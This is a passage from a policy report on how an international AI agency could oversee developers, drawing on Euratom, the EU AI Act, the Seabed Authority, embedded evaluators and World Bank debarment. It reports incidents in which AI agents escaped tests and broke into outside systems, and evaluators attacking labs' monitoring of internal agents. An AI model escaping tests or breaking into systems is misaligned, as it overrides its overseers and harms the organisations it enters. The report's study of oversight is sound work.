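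The Euratom treaty also exempts nuclear material that a government is processing for defence or keeping in a military establishment, which matters mainly for France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons. Inspectors mostly compare a company's accounts with what is in its plant, and do not routinely take the environmental measurements that might reveal a secret plant. An AI agency modelled on Euratom might likewise check declared training runs well but struggle to find hidden ones.

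### Model providers and the EU AI Act

The AI Act works much like Euratom's rules. It applies to companies directly, without needing national laws, and only the Commission may enforce its rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. France cannot exempt the French developer Mistral from these rules or enforce them leniently. The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and punish breaches only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

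The Commission acts through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as escalating. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether a provider is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 93 lets it tell the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

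The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

A later package of amendments did not postpone these powers. It added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, effective 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most AI systems, as opposed to the general-purpose models inside them.

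The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include testing models and reducing serious risks. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and that some of the questions were about copyright. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

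Some requests concerned that summer's break-ins by AI agents. The AI Office asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. It did so after deciding that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

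*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The models were escaping from tests, and the Act does not apply to testing and development before a model goes on the market, a difficulty that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. However, Article 55 requires providers to reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its use. The Commission would probably have a stronger case over a model that was already on sale than over an experimental one. A treaty could avoid the dispute by attaching the duties to training a model instead of selling it.

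By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined any model provider or restricted any model under these powers, so the stronger powers remain untested. A provider could challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the provider refused to pay, national authorities would have to enforce the fine against its assets in their countries. That is a serious threat to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have offices and many customers in Europe, but not to a developer with neither.

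### Contracts for the deep seabed

The Seabed Authority gets its power from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The states that joined the convention agreed that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the minerals in it, are the "common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any part of this area, and a company may explore or mine it only under a contract with the Authority. By joining, states gave up the right to license mining there on their own.

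A private company can apply only if it has the nationality of a member state, or if a member state or its nationals effectively control it. It also needs a sponsoring state, which vouches for it and must supervise it. If the company has the nationality of one member but is controlled by another member or its nationals, both members must sponsor it. The convention does not define "effective control". The term could mean ownership and management, in which case a subsidiary's sponsors would include the parent company's home state. It could also mean only legal authority over the company, which the state of registration always has.

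In practice, the Authority has accepted the looser reading. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, came to own one contractor registered in Nauru and another in Tonga, each sponsored only by the country where it was registered. Nauru has about 12,000 inhabitants and would earn money from the mining, so it is poorly placed to supervise strictly.

Once the contract is signed, both the Authority and the sponsoring state supervise the company. The company reports to the Authority every year and must let the Authority's inspectors board the ships and installations it uses in the area. For most breaches the Authority can warn the company or fine it in proportion to the offence. It can suspend or end the contract if the company ignores warnings and its violations are serious, persistent and wilful. The sponsoring state must have laws that make the company comply, and must enforce them with the degree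 of care that the Law of the Sea Tribunal described in 2011.

A company can challenge the Authority's decisions before the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. Except in an emergency, the Authority may not carry out a fine, suspension or termination until the company has had a reasonable chance to bring a challenge. The chamber's decisions can be enforced in member states in the same way as rulings of their own highest courts. On paper this is a better system of direct regulation than most proposals for an AI agency contain, but ending a contract hurts a company only if it cannot mine without one.

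### The Metals Company's American route

The United States never joined the convention. It regards seabed mining as one of the freedoms of the high seas, and its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine in international waters. After years of negotiation, the Authority still had no final rules for commercial mining when President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits in April 2025. Within days, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to NOAA for permission to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

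NOAA sped up the process in January 2026 by merging the reviews for exploration and for commercial mining, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). The subsidiary then filed a combined application for about 65,000 square kilometres, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance*. In April NOAA declared the application fully compliant, which meant only that it met the requirements for further review, although some headlines treated this as approval to mine. On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

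NOAA has certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres, according to *The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*. Two conservation groups sued over a certification of this kind on 30 September, claiming that NOAA had not let the public see any of the relevant material. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) calls it the first under the 1980 law since Trump took office. So the company's permits can be challenged even outside the Authority, though in American courts and under American law.

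The company has not fully left the Authority. A risk warning in The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* mentions a "dual path permitting strategy", under which it might still seek a mining contract from the Authority. In April 2026 it also added almost a decade of exploration data to the Authority's public database. In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked its legal and technical experts to report on the outcome of an inquiry and recommend what to do (quoted in Greenpeace, 2026). The company's remaining ties give the Authority some leverage, but not much. If the Authority ended the contracts of the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries, the American one could carry on, and the parent would have one less reason to cooperate.

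The Authority's members could do more than the Authority itself. The convention forbids them to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its system, so they could refuse to import the metals. They could also act against ships under their flags and against suppliers and investors in their territory. Canada, the parent company's home state, is a member. It is doubtful that any member would challenge the United States over this, but Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* warns investors that disputes may multiply among states and between states and companies.

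### Which powers an AI agency could have

| | Euratom | EU AI Act | Seabed Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company must obey | Its government transferred authority over nuclear plants | It offers a model in the EU | It signed a contract to get minerals |
| Harshest penalty | Removal of nuclear material | A fine, or withdrawal of the model from the market | End of the contract |
| Who acts if the company refuses | National authorities, on an order from the Court or the Commission | The Commission, with national authorities enforcing fines | The Authority, the sponsoring state and members' courts |
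| Main way out | Defence exemption | Leaving the market | A permit from a non-member |

Each of these bodies still needs governments to deal with a company that refuses entry. But unlike with the OPCW, the company itself is then in breach, and national authorities have a legal duty to help. All three also let the company go to court, and governments would have good reason to reject an AI agency that did not.

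The seabed model is the hardest to copy, because an AI agency has nothing comparable to mining rights to offer. Developers buy or rent their chips from other companies and train models on some state's territory. Governments could give the agency a large public data centre and let developers use it in return for inspections. This might attract universities and start-ups, but the leading labs would hardly need it. The Metals Company's application to the United States suggests that even an agency with an exclusive claim to a resource has little leverage when a powerful non-member is willing to license the company itself.

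Euratom's powers would suit an AI agency better, especially its right to enter facilities at any time and its use of administrators with a narrow task. Its founders accepted these powers partly to get American uranium. The United States could make a similar offer today by tying chip exports to inspections, much as Belfield would tie them to certification. The United Arab Emirates or Malaysia might well agree. But Euratom never covered nuclear plants in the United States, and an AI agency created this way would not cover American labs either, because the United States doesn't need any other country's supplies as badly as other countries need its chips.

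Market access is the most realistic source of power because it does not require the United States or China to join. The countries that signed the Call for Control could authorise one agency to question developers, evaluate models and impose fines on their behalf. A developer can leave Italy for a month, but it would lose far more revenue by leaving the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Türkiye together. The signatories outside the EU would have to accept decisions made abroad and set up a court that companies could use. They would also need Washington to let the developer cooperate. Under another order like the one in June, the agency could fine the developer for refusing an evaluation but would still have no access to the model.

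## Companies that accept outside inspection by agreement

The European Commission can demand access to a model sold in the EU, but developers have also let outsiders examine their work when no law required it. Some only publish a safety policy, while others have given evaluators a desk, company equipment and access to unreleased models. These arrangements didn't need a treaty, and the companies can withdraw most of them.

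### Promises and questionnaires

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The 20 included the leading American labs, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a policy before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level at which risks from its models would be intolerable and explaining how it would keep them below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

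Twelve of the 20 companies that made the Seoul pledge had published a policy by the end of 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a draft ready for the deadline but did not finish it until August 2025. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has identified elements the policies share, so the pledge seems to have made them somewhat more consistent. But each company writes its own policy and can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its policy saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The governments at Seoul did not appoint anyone to check compliance.

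In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has invited developers to report on how they follow the code. The questionnaire covers how a company identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it discloses about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and what it does for wider human interests.

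Twenty organisations answered the OECD's questions in the first round, in 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, but not Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them and, unlike the OPCW, has no inspectors. The answers could still save an AI agency some time, because several leading labs have already answered the same questions in public.

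### Tests before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Both have also let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models. In 2025 the American centre found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that would let an attacker take over a session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

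But a test just before release comes too late for some of the worst risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends partly on how well the company monitors a model during internal use, as the Medicare break-in showed, and a tester cannot learn that by examining only the model.

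### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In an early trial for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this kind of access permanently. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

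Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Both get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

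On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three will mainly inform the public. The fourth, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mostly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the clearest accounts of the terms.

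| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
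| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's terms are much more restrictive than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reached a similar view of the whole programme. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal. The ban on publishing about internal-only models is probably the worst restriction, because outsiders have no other way to test those models.

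No law obliges either company to continue. Transluce's list of terms for its pilot doesn't mention early termination, but OpenAI decides on every request for more access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator can also leave and explain why, which might embarrass the company. The US government could end part of the arrangement too, because another order like the one in June would bar any evaluator who was a foreign national.

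### What the evaluators found

A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for security and for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these by reading Anthropic's published policies. OpenAI has also let METR stress-test its monitoring, and has preliminarily agreed to another assessment, according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes.

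METR's October review of Anthropic involved much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the unredacted version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. Examples that appeared only in the unredacted version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

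METR's deeper work at Anthropic came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

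In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but if a treaty imposed extra duties at a factor of two, a regulator who read only the public version would have thought they clearly did not apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

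Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason, which may well be a good one, was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could describe the omitted material only in general terms.

Preparing for an outside inspection can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the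 search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### How independent the evaluators are

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can judge how far the pilot met the standard. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

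METR and Transluce are fairly independent financially of the companies they inspect. Neither takes payment for this work, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who come in, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may reject individual inspectors in advance.

Personal ties are a bigger problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if the rules for financial auditors applied. Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know each other, so an international agency would struggle with the same problem when it hired inspectors.

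### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, heads of government and heads of companies signed the same text in Paris, a declaration known as the Paris Call. The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list does not include Google, Meta, the US government, the Chinese government or any Chinese developer. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed, although they had not joined the Call for Control in September.

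They may have found it easier because the declaration leaves oversight with national authorities. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that those authorities set or recognise, under their oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The text does not propose an international inspectorate, and on serious incidents it offers only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The wording apparently changed around the time of signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds verification.

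Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They make a weaker promise to support outside evaluation where appropriate and in line with existing arrangements, which OpenAI could keep without giving its assessors any more access. It is also unclear which national standards the American companies have promised to meet, since their government did not sign and apparently has no binding standard for frontier models. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

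### Whether inspection works without penalties

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also doubts that private evaluators can stay independent. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if they earn as much, the money will probably come from the company's own investors. He compares private evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

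Enron is an awkward example for him because American law required the company to have an outside auditor. Its auditor, Andersen, still failed. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. A legal duty to admit inspectors is therefore not enough if the company pays them.

Karpf makes a stronger point about the lack of penalties. OpenAI promised employee-level access in September but only limited pilots in November, and nobody could make it do more. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI wasn't forced to accept them, but without that force a developer with something to hide can refuse. Amodei himself now wants a law that would make evaluators compulsory.

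In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could join the argument, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were. She thinks a lasting reduction in the risk will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and across borders.

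This is a good reason to value voluntary access even if Karpf is right about enforcement. An OPCW inspector knows what a nerve agent is and how to test for one. If an AI treaty came into force tomorrow, its inspectors would have few comparable tests. They could start with METR's methods for attacking a monitoring system and its practice of disclosing whether a redaction affected its conclusions. But Cotra's argument depends on publication, and Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of what other companies and scientists would need to learn from the work.

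An agency or a national regulator could avoid part of this problem by reading the full reports in confidence. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A treaty could require each member state to make developers send the unredacted version to its regulator too. Unlike Transluce, the regulator could have the power to fine the company or stop a training run.

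## Penalising companies without a treaty over them: World Bank debarment

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise risks little except its reputation. The World Bank can penalise companies more heavily, although no treaty gives it authority over them. The Bank is an organisation of states that lends money to poorer governments, which then hire contractors to build roads, install software or advise ministries. Søreide, Gröning and Wandall (2016), in *An Efficient Anticorruption Sanctions Regime?*, note that the Bank cannot summon anyone to court, so it can punish a dishonest contractor only by refusing to finance the contractor's work. The Bank calls this exclusion debarment and has used it since 1999.

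### From the contract to the blacklist

The World Bank gets its authority over a company from the tender documents. Its procurement rules require borrowing governments to apply its anti-corruption guidelines, which set out the Bank's rights to inspect, audit and sanction, as the World Bank (2025) explains in a presentation on business integrity. A company that bids accepts those terms, wherever it is registered.

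The World Bank can sanction companies for fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction. Fraud covers any misrepresentation that knowingly or recklessly misleads someone to gain a benefit or avoid an obligation. It is the most common allegation, and appeared in 64 per cent of first-tier cases and settlements in the latest reported year, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026).

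The Bank's investigators, the Integrity Vice Presidency, pass cases they think they can prove to a separate official, the Suspension and Debarment Officer. According to McLean, Ha and Jung's *Crime and Punishment in Development Banks*, if the evidence is sufficient, the officer sends the company a notice with the allegations and a recommended sanction. From then on, the company cannot sign new Bank-financed contracts. If the company does not contest the case, the recommended sanction takes effect. If it does, the Sanctions Board, made up of seven outsiders, considers the evidence afresh, and its decision is final. The misconduct need only be more probable than not, which is much easier to prove than guilt in a criminal court. Over the ten years to June 2025, the Board took about ten months on average to decide an appeal.

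The World Bank's *WBG Sanctioning Guidelines* (2024) start from a three-year debarment with conditional release, meaning that the company stays excluded until three years have passed and it has met conditions such as disciplining the staff responsible or running a credible compliance programme. The guidelines suggest adding one to five years if the misconduct was severe, and another one to five if it caused harm, for example by endangering public safety. Cooperation can cut the period by up to half. In minor cases, the Bank can issue a public reprimand or impose "conditional non-debarment", which lets a company keep bidding as long as it meets its conditions. The Bank mostly reserves indefinite debarment for individuals, companies they closely hold, and shell companies.

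The Bank lists every debarred firm online, with the grounds for debarment, and updates the list every three hours. Mayer Brown's lawyers write that lenders and merger partners treat a listing as a warning sign, so debarment can harm a firm's business well beyond Bank projects.

### Cross-debarment

Since 2010, a firm debarred by one big development bank has usually been barred by four others too. Under the World Bank's *Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions*, the World Bank and the African, Asian, European and Inter-American development banks enforce each other's decisions if the initial debarment exceeds one year. The decision must be public, and the bank must have made it within ten years of the misconduct, based on its own findings rather than those of a court or another body. A bank can decline to enforce a particular decision for legal or institutional reasons, but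 it must tell the others.

The agreement covers fraud, corruption, coercion and collusion, but not obstruction, so a company debarred only for hiding documents from one bank's investigators could still work for the other four. An AI agency should penalise obstruction too, because a developer that has falsified a test has a strong reason to withhold the logs.

In the year to June 2025, the latest with annual figures, the Bank received 4,268 complaints, considered 371 of them actionable, and opened 65 external investigations. According to the World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion*, the Bank debarred 28 firms and individuals, all with conditional release, for minimum periods ranging from 15 months to five years and five months. It gave lighter sanctions to four more and recognised 20 debarments by other development banks. Twelve of the 28 had not contested the officer's recommendation,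 and the other 16 had settled. The Sanctions Board decided only two cases, clearing two firms and one individual.

### SNC-Lavalin

In April 2013 the World Bank (2013) debarred the main subsidiary of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering group, and more than 100 affiliates for ten years, which good behaviour could reduce to eight. It was then the longest debarment ever agreed in a settlement with the Bank. Investigators had looked into allegations that the subsidiary conspired to bribe officials in Bangladesh over a contract for the Padma bridge, and then found misconduct in a Cambodian electricity project as well. The subsidiary accounted for more than 60 per cent of the group's business. The rest of the group could still bid but faced debarment if it broke the agreement.

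The company paid no fine, and the direct loss was small. SNC-Lavalin (2013) told investors that projects financed by the five banks brought in about 1 per cent of its annual revenue. But within weeks Canada's aid agency said it would also exclude firms the Bank had sanctioned for corruption, according to Global Construction Review's *SNC-Lavalin now banned from Canadian foreign-aid projects* (2013).

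The Bank lifted the sanctions in April 2021, two years early. By then, SNC-Lavalin had replaced its senior management and board members, appointed a chief integrity officer who reported to the board, and set up an investigation team separate from its auditors (SNC-Lavalin, 2021). It checked every outside partner, considered integrity when setting bonuses, and paid an independent firm to run an anonymous hotline. An independent monitor had followed its progress for the Bank.

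These changes are substantial, but the Bank was only partly responsible for them. Canadian police charged the company in 2015 over its conduct in Libya, and it settled in 2019 with a fine of $280 million, as The Canadian Press' *SNC-Lavalin says World Bank removes company from its blacklist two years early* (2021) reports. From December 2015 it could keep its Canadian government contracts only under a separate agreement, which had its own monitor. The risk of losing those contracts gave the company reason to reform whatever the Bank did.

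### Whether debarment changes conduct

There is little evidence that debarment makes companies more honest. Auriol and Søreide (2017), in *An Economic Analysis of Debarment*, quote a UN report's claim that debarment is an effective tool against corruption, but write that they could find no research to support it. In their model, debarment deters bribery only if a firm has a fair chance of being caught and expects to win valuable public contracts in future. A firm with many rivals expects to win few contracts, so it has little to lose from debarment. Debarment can also make price-fixing easier, because it leaves fewer bidders.

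Debarment can certainly hurt companies. Szerman (2022) compared Brazilian firms barred from public contracts with similar firms and found that the barred firms shed many workers and were more likely to close. Workers' annual earnings fell by about 22 per cent. Lost government revenue drove these effects, which supports the view that debarment is powerful when a firm depends on the contracts it loses. But closing a firm does not reform it, and the study did not measure whether the surviving firms paid fewer bribes.

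The Bank's release figures are only indirect evidence about bribery. Thirty-nine per cent of the firms and individuals that the Sanctions Board has sanctioned since it began have won release. Most of those released had to satisfy the Bank's compliance officer. The Bank revised the officer's standards in November 2025, for the first time in 15 years, according to *World Bank’s Revised Integrity Compliance Guidelines* (Eastwood, Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2026). A good compliance programme probably reduces bribery, but a firm that has one may still pay bribes.

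### Due process, and who gets punished

The Bank investigates, suspends and sanctions companies, and no outside court hears appeals. Suspension begins before the company has had a hearing. According to Hogan Lovells, since November 2023 the first-tier office has been able to withhold sensitive evidence from the accused company, for instance to protect a witness, provided the company can still defend itself. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the Bank was immune and did not have to give its documents to a court trying former SNC-Lavalin employees, CTV News reported. The prosecution later collapsed when a judge excluded wiretap evidence, and two former executives and a businessman were acquitted. The acquittals show how differently a case can end in a court with strict rules of evidence, but they don't prove that the Bank was wrong about the company, which had settled and which the Bank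 judged by a lower standard of proof.

The Sanctions Board is a real check for respondents who reach it, and it cleared two firms last year, but few get that far. Of the 850 respondents sanctioned in public-sector projects between fiscal years 2007 and 2025, the Board sanctioned only 162. Respondents can also send the first-tier officer a written explanation, but in 446 of 641 instances they did not. Some presumably knew they were guilty, and others may have been small firms that could not afford a lawyer in Washington.

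Large firms have other advantages. Siemens settled with the Bank by promising $100 million for anti-corruption work, and the Bank debarred only parts of the group. Governments that run their own blacklists often exempt suppliers they need. After the bribery scandal at Brazil's state oil company, Petrobras, the law required the government to exclude all the construction companies in the cartel, but the government made exceptions because it needed them to build infrastructure. Auriol and Søreide warn that governments making such exemptions end up condoning crime by the strongest firms, which may owe their position to bribery.

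McLean and colleagues found that the World Bank imposes longer debarments on firms from more corrupt countries and from countries that award more contracts to domestic suppliers. They suggest the Bank is singling out countries where its rules are broken most. Søreide and colleagues complain that the Bank punishes suppliers, while the governments that took the bribes or failed to stop them are seldom held responsible. The Bank has to keep lending to those governments but has no such duty to contractors.

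### An exclusion list for AI developers

An AI agency could use the same method without a treaty that binds developers. Its members would put a clause in their contracts for AI services, their terms for using public supercomputers and their chip licences. A developer that signed would agree to keep complete records of its safety tests, let the agency inspect them, and accept that all members would exclude it if it falsified a result.

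Suppose a developer wants to sell a model to Canada's health ministry and train its next one on a public supercomputer in Finland. Both contracts require the developer to test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. It runs the test 20 times, deletes the four runs in which the model gave dangerous help, and reports 16 clean results. An employee tells the agency, whose investigators find the missing runs in the computing logs. The developer's report would easily meet the Bank's definition of fraud.

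The agency's first-tier officer would suspend the developer from new contracts, and an independent board would hear any appeal. Under something like the Bank's guidelines, the developer might be debarred for three years, plus one or two more for endangering public safety. To have the debarment lifted, it would have to let outside evaluators repeat the test and show that its staff could no longer delete results unnoticed. If an appeal took ten months, the developer might release several new models before the board decided, so the suspension would matter more than it does for a road builder. A mistaken suspension would also do more damage, so the board would need much shorter deadlines.

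The rule would punish developers for lying about a test, not for building a dangerous model. This is useful because a developer that honestly reported a bad result would not be punished. But the contracts would have to specify the test exactly. If a developer promises only to test "responsibly", nobody can prove that it lied. Ajeya Cotra makes this objection to most of today's safety claims.

| What the developer would lose | Who would have to agree | How it could manage without |
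|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Procurement ministries, and parliaments where the law limits the grounds for exclusion | Sell to private customers |
| Public supercomputers | The governments and universities that own them | Use its own data centres or rent from a cloud company |
| New chips that need a licence | The exporting state, above all the United States | Keep using old chips or design its own |

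Government contracts are the easiest place to start. Exclusion rules are already common, and the World Bank Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026) describes a directory covering more than 36 jurisdictions. Members would need to recognise the agency's findings under those rules. Many would also have to check that this was compatible with the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. According to the World Bank's *Global Suspension & Debarment Directory* (2021), the agreement sets minimum requirements for national purchasing systems and had 21 parties, covering 48 WTO members, in 2021. The developer's home state would not have to agree, so the countries that signed the Call for Control could begin without the United States.

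They could not do the same with chips, because the United States would have to refuse licences when an international body told it to, possibly for an American company's foreign data centres. American agencies already act on each other's decisions. *Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee (ISDC)* explains that a debarment from federal grants by one agency applies across the government. But American agencies have not traditionally excluded firms automatically because the World Bank did.

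The Bank's system depends on firms wanting the contracts it finances, and a leading developer may have little interest in public contracts. If it earns most of its money from private customers and trains on chips it already owns, exclusion might cost it less than a fine under the EU AI Act. It would eventually need new chips, but a company such as Google, which designs its own, would be less exposed even then. SNC-Lavalin did settle when only 1 per cent of its revenue was at stake, and banks or insurers might also drop a developer that had faked a safety test. But SNC-Lavalin had Canadian public contracts to protect as well, and a developer with millions of private subscribers may have no equivalent.

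Members might also be afraid to exclude a developer. According to OECD figures that Auriol and Søreide cite, only two of 427 foreign bribery cases led to debarment. If three or four companies make the best models, a defence ministry that relies on one of them will ask for an exemption like the one Brazil's builders got. Members could strengthen the penalty by also excluding contractors that use the developer's models. Private customers would then have to choose between the developer and their own government work. That might deter even a rich developer, but it would give many more companies a reason to lobby for exemptions. Without this wider exclusion, the penalty would most hurt a small developer that depends on public contracts and borrowed compute, and whose models are probably not the most dangerous.

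## Giving companies a seat or a vote

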